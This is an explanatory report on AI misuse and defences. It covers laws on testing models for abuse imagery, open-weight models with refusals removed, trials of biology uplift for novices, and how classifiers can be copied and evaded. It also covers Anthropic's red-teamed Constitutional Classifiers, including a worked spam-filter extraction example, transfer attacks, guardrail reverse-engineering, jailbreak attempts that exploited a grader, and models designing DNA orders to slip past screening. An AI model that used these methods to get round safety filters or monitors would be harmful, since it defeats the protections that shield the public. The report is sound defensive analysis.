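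On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill to address this problem. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a legal defence for authorised testers whose tests produce illegal images. These testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The bill already contained a power to authorise tests of purpose-built abuse generators, which the amendments widened to AI models generally. The amendments also cover extreme pornography and intimate images of people who have not consented, according to a letter from the Home Office minister (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*).

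The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but this did not authorise anyone to start testing. The defence depends on regulations, which the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says Parliament must approve in draft. Ministers also choose when much of the Act takes effect. A first group of provisions came into force on 29 June, but *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by the training company Datalaw, describes many of the new offences as not yet in force. It is unclear whether ministers have authorised any testers yet.

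Even under the regulations, testing will be voluntary. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that no law requires companies to test models for this risk before release or to share the results, and it wants the government to make testing compulsory. For open models, much will depend on whether the regulations let testers fine-tune a model to produce abuse imagery, since the Act makes it a crime to adapt a model for that purpose.

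### The position in the United States

American law depends more on whether the image shows a real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly computer-generated child pornography, partly because making it did not involve abusing a child. Prosecutors can still use child pornography laws when an AI image depicts an identifiable child. When the child is entirely invented, they generally use obscenity law and must prove that the image is obscene.

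In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. The following year a district judge ruled that the Constitution protected private possession of such images in the home, but not producing or distributing them. The government appealed. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation found that no federal law specifically banned image generators built to produce child abuse imagery. The STOP CSAM Act, which senators reintroduced in May 2025, would make companies liable for hosting or promoting abuse material, with fines of up to $1 million, or $5 million if a child is harmed.

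In 2025, US federal law gave red teams no equivalent of the British testing defence. It gave a defence to someone who had fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed or reported them, but that defence covered only possession. A tester who set out to make a model produce such an image could not rely on it.

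## Language models with their refusals removed

Some people alter open-weight language models so that they stop refusing harmful requests, then share the modified models. Thousands are easy to find. How much they help people commit crimes is harder to establish, because instructions for a weapon cause harm only if someone manages to follow them.

### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique by the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched for models altered by any method. It ran 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, checked everything 15 prolific accounts had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It counted 3,471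 original modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on home computers.

The originals alone number a little over half of Michigan Public's figure, and the originals and copies together are nearly double it. Two counts from 2025 that 10a Labs cites also differ, with Sokhansanj profiling 8,608 models and Lin and colleagues identifying about 11,000. The newest count leaves out private collections and Chinese sharing sites, and its error is unknown because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement.

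Removing refusals has become quick and cheap, and the number of new original modified models rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. Of the entries, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to suit a laptop, while Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, has 501 billion. A count of modified models is therefore a poor guide to how many people have uncensored access to a very capable one.

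Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all its models, but 10a Labs reports that further copies persist elsewhere.

Download figures are a poor measure of harm, partly because they don't record what people ask the models. Alice, a security company that tests models for their developers, cites downloads in the millions. That count can overstate the number of users, since an automated script may fetch the same file every night and a hobbyist may try ten versions of one model and delete nine. It can also understate the number, since someone can download a model once and pass it to a hundred people.

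Programs built on the models give a better idea of what the models are used for. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a modified model. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. The researchers classed 411 applications, a quarter, as malicious by design, meaning that their makers intended them for hacking, fraud or similar ends. They classed the rest as ambiguous. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), an average of seven each, so many have probably attracted few users. The existence of a program designed for fraud does not show that anyone has used it to defraud people.

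### What exposed servers were set up to do

Some people who run models on their own machines leave them reachable from the internet, which gives outsiders a rare view of private use. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning for computers that exposed Ollama, a free program for running language models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The most common models were ordinary releases from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

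On some servers the researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. At least 201 servers, about one in 870, used standard "uncensored" prompts that instructed the model to drop its safeguards. This is a minimum because most prompts were hidden. It also isn't a count of models with altered weights, since an operator doesn't need such a prompt if the model's refusals have already been removed, and a model that still has them may ignore it.

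A Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026) gives a broader estimate, from researchers who could see prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those models could enable harmful activity. That is about 1.9% of all the models observed, but the share among the other three quarters is unknown. Potential uses included hacking, harassment, theft of personal data, scams and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne described the uses as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

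Anyone who finds an open server can misuse it, for example to write thousands of spam messages, while the owner pays for the electricity. Many of the servers run on home internet connections, which websites tend to trust, so an attacker could also use them to disguise where malicious traffic comes from. Nearly half of the servers advertised models that could run code or operate other software, which makes them more dangerous when hijacked than servers that only write text.

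### Criminal use and researchers' tests

A system prompt shows what an operator prepared a model to do, but it does not show that a crime occurred. Criminal marketplaces provide more direct evidence. In a 2024 study that 10a Labs summarises, Lin and colleagues examined underground sellers of AI services and identified the techniques that malicious actors there used to remove safeguards from open-weight models. The study establishes that criminals have modified such models for their own purposes, but not how many victims they reached or whether a closed model would have worked as well for them.

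Misuse of closed services is better documented because their providers can monitor it. SentinelLABS notes that these providers have reported criminal organisations and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and network intrusions. No provider monitors a model running on a private computer, and a phishing email carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it. The shortage of confirmed cases involving open text models is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare. Abuse images are easier to document because investigators can find the pictures.

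Much of the recent evidence on extremism comes from tests. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, built a benchmark to compare how willing and how able leading models are to help a terrorist. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes poor results overall in the first pilot and almost no safeguards left on the modified open-weight models. These results show what the models will answer, but not that any terrorist has asked or that the answers would work. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes a test that calls for the same caution, in which researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tried.

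The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, written by Stephen Casper and others in October 2026, still describes the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists as a future event. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects extremists to use AI opportunistically, above all for propaganda and recruitment, and expects the effects to build up gradually.

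### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

Research on uplift focuses mainly on biological weapons, because even a small chance of a pandemic matters. Benchmarks suggest that models contain a great deal of relevant knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). This left open whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work.

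*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

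The main measure was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who completed the programme | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The cell-growing result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants but passed it among those who completed the programme. The group with models also grew cells about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people succeeded in this group than in the other.

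Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore slightly reduce the success rate or more than double it. The trial was too small to narrow this range because so few people in either group succeeded. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the central tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

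Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The survey's forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models.

Participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Most of these models were available when the trial began in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available about three-quarters of the way through. They are a reasonable substitute for open-weight models run without external filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading models in November 2025. If that gap has held, people can probably now download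 models at least as capable as most of those in the trial.

### Whether bad advice or unskilled hands held novices back

One reading of the trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice and text can't replace. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model, which fits this reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a second explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks.

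The reanalysis focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces and a method for joining them, a step that requires only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the others lacked laboratory skill. However, many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

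If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The number might be lower, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, frequent wrong advice from the models explains part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models could well show more uplift.

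Models already give novices large uplift on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices using models, with up to 13 hours allowed for the hardest problems. These novices beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

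*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Accurate guidance is some evidence of danger, but many people in the laboratory trial had help available and still failed.

### A small trial with open-weight models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of open-weight models that the company Reflection ran before releasing Beam. Reflection recruited 20 people with no scientific education, gave half of them Beam and half the Chinese model Kimi K3, and allowed them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. An expert scored the plans on 14 points, and nobody did any laboratory work.

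Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one participant, who scored 56, accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model offers a novice material uplift, but the trial can't support so firm a conclusion because it had no internet-only group for comparison. The zeros suggest that most novices make no progress in five hours. The score of 56 matters more for security because people fear rare successes, but one result can't separate the model's contribution from that participant's ability or luck.

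Refusals may explain some of the difference. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Someone who removed Beam's refusals might get more out of it than these participants did. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Knowledge, skill, materials and intent

A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs a sound plan, the skill to carry it out and the right materials. As a rough approximation, if the three are independent:

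chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying it out × chance of getting the materials

Suppose a novice's chances of completing three required steps are 10%, 5% and 10%. The chance of completing all three is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An adviser who raises the first chance to 100% makes success ten times as likely, but still only one in 200. A trained biologist might start with chances of 80%, 60% and 10%, or 4.8% overall, which the same adviser would raise to 6%. The biologist's relative gain is only a quarter, but it adds 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for the novice. Trials with novices could therefore miss the people to whom a model adds the most danger.

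Open-weight models have lowered the knowledge barrier more than any other. Reflection tested 13 of them on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

Skill still appears to be a substantial barrier, though the reanalysis of the Active Site trial makes it look smaller than it first did. The trial didn't test whether participants could obtain materials, since the organisers provided the laboratory and its supplies. Models may help with that too. In one of Reflection's tests, models tried to design DNA orders that would escape the checks suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Judges gave Kimi K3's designs an average of 46% and Beam's 28%. The test covered only ten sequences and nobody ordered any DNA, so a real supplier might still have caught them.

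A model can do more of the work in crimes that consist mostly of writing, such as phishing or propaganda, because little remains to be done after the text is written except sending it to people. But refusals were never much of an obstacle to some of this writing, because a request for a polite email from a bank looks the same whether or not the sender is honest.

Harmful intent has to come from the user, and many people have harmless reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse: novelists write about murder, security staff need to test their own systems, and others are curious or tired of refusals to innocent questions. The GitHub figures are consistent with this, since ordinary chatbots were the largest category. A modified model is therefore a minor concern when judged by its typical user.

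One argument for concern is that even if most users of these models are harmless, total harm depends on the few who mean to cause it. If a million people used the models and 99.99% were harmless, the other 100 would be a threat. A hundred new fraudsters would add modestly to the world's fraud, but the harm from a single person able to start a pandemic would outweigh the benefits to everyone else. The strength of this argument depends on whether any of those 100 has the skill and materials, lacks the knowledge, and would have been stopped by a refusal. Scale AI, which helped to run the computer-based study, reports that refusals seemed to matter little to the study's participants. Refusals may matter more for openly criminal requests.

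## Copying a deployed classifier and attacking the copy

An attacker who probes a classifier on its owner's servers risks losing their account. With a close copy of the classifier, the attacker can try a million disguised messages in private and send the real service only the ones that fooled the copy.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that extraction is often a step towards another attack. Spam filters, malware detectors and chatbot filters are natural targets because their owners rely partly on attackers not knowing exactly what gets flagged.

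### Recovering a classifier from its scores

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries this can take. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common kind of classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds an offset, and converts the total into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of feature values, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each feature value times its weight, and b is the offset. The left side is the log-odds, which anyone can calculate from the score, so each exact score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and offset. A classifier with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to calculate them all.

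Suppose a spam filter counts links and suspicious phrases, and flags a message when its score is at least 0.5. An attacker sends three messages:

| Links | Suspicious phrases | Score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.047 | −3 | b = −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 | w₁ + b = −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.269 | −1 | w₂ + b = −1 |

The weights are therefore 1 for a link and 2 for a phrase, and the filter flags a message when its links plus twice its phrases come to 3 or more. The attacker now knows that a message with two links and no suspicious phrases will get through. The queries have to vary both features independently, because the attacker could not learn the weight on phrases from messages with zero, one and two links but no phrases.

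If the service returns only a label, all three answers are "harmless". A filter that never flags anything would give the same answers, as would infinitely many others. The attacker has to search for the points where the label changes, and each answer only narrows the range. The attacker can never learn the scale of the weights from labels, because doubling the weights and the offset leaves every label the same, but someone who only wants to evade the filter doesn't need the scale.

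Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference on models they had trained themselves as stand-ins for confidential ones:

| Target | Service returns | Average queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Exact scores | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, two classes | Labels only | 827 | Over 99% |
| Small neural network | Exact scores | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
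| Small neural network | Labels only | 108,200 | 99.2% |

A more precise label-only method for the logistic models took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as with scores. The neural networks had only 20 units in their hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence about whether a large modern model can be copied exactly. They do show that hiding the scores slows extraction but doesn't prevent it. The number of queries depends on the size of the model, not on how much data its owner collected to train it. At Google's 2016 prices, copying any of the two-class logistic models would have cost less than ten cents.

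Proofpoint's commercial email filter later had the same weakness. It wrote spam scores into message headers, and researchers used those scores to build a copy of the filter. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that an attacker could use what the copy revealed to write malicious emails that receive favourable scores.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how much this mattered and rated the severity as low. According to the company, the copied score was an intermediate one that didn't directly determine which emails were blocked, the spam rules changed every five minutes, and most customers also used a second engine that adapted to each recipient. NIST lists the case among demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to real attacks.

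### Attacks that transfer from a surrogate

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees what it is. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network took one of them for a yield sign. The efficient way to find such a change is to calculate how each pixel affects the output, which requires the model's weights. A hosted classifier's weights are secret, but an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. This tendency, called transfer, lets an attacker do the calculation on a surrogate model and then try the result on the target.

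Papernot and colleagues tested this on image classifiers hosted by three companies. They uploaded pictures of handwritten digits to MetaMind, which trained a classifier on them and returned only labels. Starting with 150 other digit images, the researchers used the classifier's labels to train a surrogate. The surrogate classified 81% of digits correctly, compared with 95% for the target, but the target misclassified 84.24% of the images altered using the surrogate. A second surrogate, which started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, was only 67% accurate, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the images altered using it. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of altered images, although the surrogates used against them were only logistic regressions.

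So an attacker can use a poor copy, as long as it responds to changes roughly as the target does. The copy can even be a different type of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could each stand in for every kind of classifier in the study except decision trees. NIST's survey of explanations for this suggests that models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

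These experiments are a decade old, and the researchers attacked only classifiers they had set up in their own accounts. Digit images are also unusually easy to attack. An attacker can change each pixel by an amount too small to notice, whereas a changed word is visible and may alter the meaning of a sentence.

Downloadable generative models make parts of copying a classifier and attacking the copy easier. Papernot and colleagues found that a surrogate learned nothing useful from labels on random noise, probably because noise doesn't resemble real inputs. A language model can write thousands of realistic queries at little cost. It is also a strong starting point for the surrogate, because it already represents grammar and meaning and needs only fine-tuning on the target's answers. OpenAI similarly turned existing language models into detectors of GPT-2's text. Because the attacker has the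 surrogate's weights, they can calculate how each word affects its output. The owner of a filter can use the same methods to test it before attackers do.

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that surrogates could predict the decisions of the safety filters on several current chatbots, including for a kind of attack the surrogates had not been trained on.

Criminals may seldom need to copy a classifier to evade it. In a study described by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. However, a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the sample could have missed the most skilled attackers.

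### Training against the worst case

Some early defences made it harder to calculate how a classifier responds to small changes. The attack by Papernot and colleagues got past them, because the surrogate on which they did the calculation had no such defence. A sturdier approach is adversarial training, which changes what the classifier learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

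min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an input, y its correct class, and θ the classifier's weights. The loss L grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a set S of permitted changes, such as shifting each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner maximum is the loss from the most damaging permitted change, and E averages this over the data. The outer minimum means choosing the weights that make this average smallest. Ordinary training is the special case in which δ is always zero. In practice, the developer repeatedly attacks the current classifier and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels.

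The toy spam filter shows how making a classifier more robust can make it less accurate. A spam message with two suspicious phrases and no links has log-odds of 1, so the filter flags it. If S allows a spammer to disguise one phrase, the log-odds fall to −1 and the message gets through. Raising the offset from −3 to −2 would catch it, but the filter would also flag every innocent message with a single suspicious phrase. A better classifier might find other features that separate disguised spam from innocent messages, but NIST describes the conflict between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

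Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier that stayed over 89% accurate against their strongest attacks, and a classifier of small colour photographs that was 46% accurate. Against attacks transferred from other models, their accuracy was over 95% and 64%. An attacker with only a surrogate model therefore did less damage than one with the actual weights.

The networks had to be much larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary inputs accurately, and generating new attacks throughout training takes more computation. The training also protects only against the changes in S, and only if it finds something close to the worst of them. A limit on how much each pixel can change is easy to define, but nobody has comparably defined all the ways to reword a dangerous request. New defences also often fail because they were not tested hard enough. NIST cites one group of researchers who defeated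 13 published defences.

### Making the copy harder to build

Other defences aim to deny the attacker a good surrogate by making the service's answers coarser, for instance by rounding. If the service rounds to one decimal place, a score of 0.1 could mean anything from 0.05 to 0.15, which puts the log-odds anywhere between about −2.9 and −1.7. The attacker's equations no longer have one exact solution. But the rounding has to be severe to matter much. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places gave no protection, and that even with two or three, extraction worked far better than with labels alone. Rounding also takes information away from honest customers, such as an email administrator who uses the scores to send borderline messages to a person for checking.

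Limiting queries works best with coarse answers. A limit of 100 queries a day doesn't slow an attacker who needs 41, but it delays one who needs 2,050 by about three weeks. The same limit would make the service useless to a website that checks thousands of comments an hour, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

To counter that, the operator can look for suspicious patterns across all accounts, but this means storing and comparing the queries of many people, nearly all of them innocent. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) warns of significant privacy risks from such pooling and adds that attackers can often evade existing methods for detecting malicious queries. NIST likewise advises caution about relying on query limits and detection against well-resourced attackers.

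An operator can also run several classifiers and block whatever any of them flags. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful inputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only 0.1% of harmful inputs but wrongly flag about 3% of harmless ones. Transfer would make the miss rate higher under attack, because an input that fools one classifier is likely to fool the others. Combining classifiers is most useful when they have different training data and examine different things, such as a message and its sender's history. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that combined classifiers would be harder to copy but did not test this. The operator also has to pay to run and maintain them all.

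Frequent updates, such as Proofpoint's, can make a copy out of date. They help only if the changes affect what the attacker has learned, and each update may introduce new mistakes.

### A weakness that vendors repaired

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could extract part of a commercial language model. The model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, while h is usually a few thousand, so every full list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h patterns. If h were 2, any third list would be a weighted sum of the first two, provided those two differed in more than scale. The researchers could find h by collecting enough lists and counting how many were independent. They could also recover the layer's weights, except for a transformation that the scores don't determine.

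No vendor displayed the full lists, but OpenAI and Google let customers raise or lower the chances of particular words and see some of the resulting probabilities, from which the researchers could work out the rest. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed these values but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but chose not to extract either.

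OpenAI had approved the experiments in advance, and the researchers deleted the extracted data afterwards. In an accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they say that in December 2023 they warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, then waited the customary 90 days. Google changed its service, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. Both companies restricted customers from adjusting word probabilities and viewing them in the same query. The attack was still possible but considerably more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that it was ten times cheaper with both features than without. Removing the adjustment feature entirely would have been safer, but customers had legitimate uses for it, such as keeping answers to a fixed format. Anthropic had never offered the feature, so its models were not vulnerable.

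One layer is far from a working copy, and the researchers doubt that the method can be extended to a second. They leave open whether the method is more dangerous than distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers without recovering the original weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) separates this copying of a model's abilities from attempts to extract its training data or hidden prompts.

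The case is good evidence for telling vendors first and publishing afterwards. Another team independently found the same flaw at about the same time, so silence would probably not have kept it secret for long. The vendors could repair the flaw because the models ran on their own servers.

### Whether to publish safety classifiers

Some developers publish the weights of their safety classifiers, which gives attackers an exact copy without any extraction. Meta has done this with Llama Guard, a family of models that check the requests sent to a chatbot and the answers it gives. OpenAI did the same in October 2025 with two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which reason about whether a text breaks a written policy supplied by the operator.

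OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the larger model with others. In the company's internal test, a model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. ToxicChat, a public test scored by F1, uses questions people had asked a chatbot.

| Model | Internal test, all policies correct | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|
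| OpenAI's unpublished safety classifier | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the safety training | 32.5% | 76.7% |

ROOST, which builds open safety tools and worked on the release, describes it in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as access to a moderation model "currently used" in important products. But OpenAI's results list the published and internal models separately, with different scores, so an attacker who studies the downloaded model is not studying exactly what protects ChatGPT.

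Publishing a classifier helps websites that can't afford to build one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model to developers who lack enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk. A small forum can write its own rules and check posts against them without sending its users' messages to another company. Outside researchers can also check whether the classifier treats some groups or languages unfairly. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. It also says the model is slow and expensive enough that the company runs smaller classifiers before using its internal version.

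Publishing a classifier's weights lets an attacker test disguises against them indefinitely, and a disguise that works may succeed on every site that uses the same model.

Releasing the safety-trained model added less risk than this suggests, because attackers already had reasonable surrogates. On ToxicChat, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored less than three points below the version trained for safety. But the gap was much wider on the internal test, so the release may have given attackers a better surrogate for classifiers that apply complicated policies.

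Operators can also keep important parts of their systems secret. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that each operator supplies its own policy, definitions and thresholds, which are not in the downloaded weights. An operator can also train the model further on private examples or combine it with classifiers of a different design. Because attacks can transfer between models, these changes are unlikely to stop every attack developed on the public version. OpenAI's evaluation doesn't measure how many would still work, which would be a better indication of the risk to operators than the accuracy scores.

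The case for publishing a classifier's weights is strong when it handles everyday moderation of insults, spam and harassment. Many sites need such a classifier, a single miss does limited harm, and moderators can correct mistakes afterwards. The case is weaker for a filter, such as Anthropic's, that stops a closed model from helping with biological weapons. Few organisations besides AI developers need one, and a single miss could be disastrous. Its developer can get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by giving vetted testers access while keeping the weights private.

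## Constitutional Classifiers: a filter redesigned after red-teaming

In early 2025 Anthropic described a filter meant to stop its closed Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hundreds of people have attacked versions of the filter at Anthropic's invitation, and the company has used the successful attacks to redesign it.

The filter mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of dangerous questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. A jailbreak that gets one answer is of limited use to them, whereas a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

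### From written rules to a working filter

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list of permitted content is essential because a classifier trained on too few harmless chemistry examples may start blocking chemistry in general.

Anthropic then uses a language model without refusal training to write requests in every category of the constitution, and answers to them. Software translates and rewords these examples or disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. The researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for cases of real misuse.

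The 2025 system used these examples to train two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read Claude's answer as Claude wrote it, so that users could see the answer appear word by word instead of waiting for a check at the end. After each token (a word or piece of a word), this output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. The researchers trained the output classifier on the opening portions of answers, but labelled each answer only as a whole.

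### The prototype and its 183 attackers

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the paper's summary gives the figure as "over 3,000".

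A language model graded the answers against those of a Claude model without safeguards. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers, and the best participant had passing answers to six questions across all their reports.

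An attacker who gets a detailed answer six times out of ten is still unlikely to get every answer needed for a weapon that requires many steps. With a 60% chance at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind to illustrate how the filter could reduce uplift. The model probably overstates the filter's benefit, because an attacker can retry a failed step or look up the missing answer elsewhere.

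The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Because a filter can resist jailbreaks simply by refusing more requests, the prototype's success in the test is modest evidence that the method works. The participants did find weak points, many of them outside the classifiers. The highest-scoring reports mostly came from exploiting the grader, either by rewording questions until they were nearly innocent or by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right things. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be the result of a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output.

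Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is fair as a point about the filter's coverage. Anthropic's choice makes more sense if the attacker is a novice who needs every step than if the attacker is an expert who is missing one. When Anthropic later deployed the classifiers, it said that they did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts that are already easy to find.

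### Fewer refusals, then a public challenge

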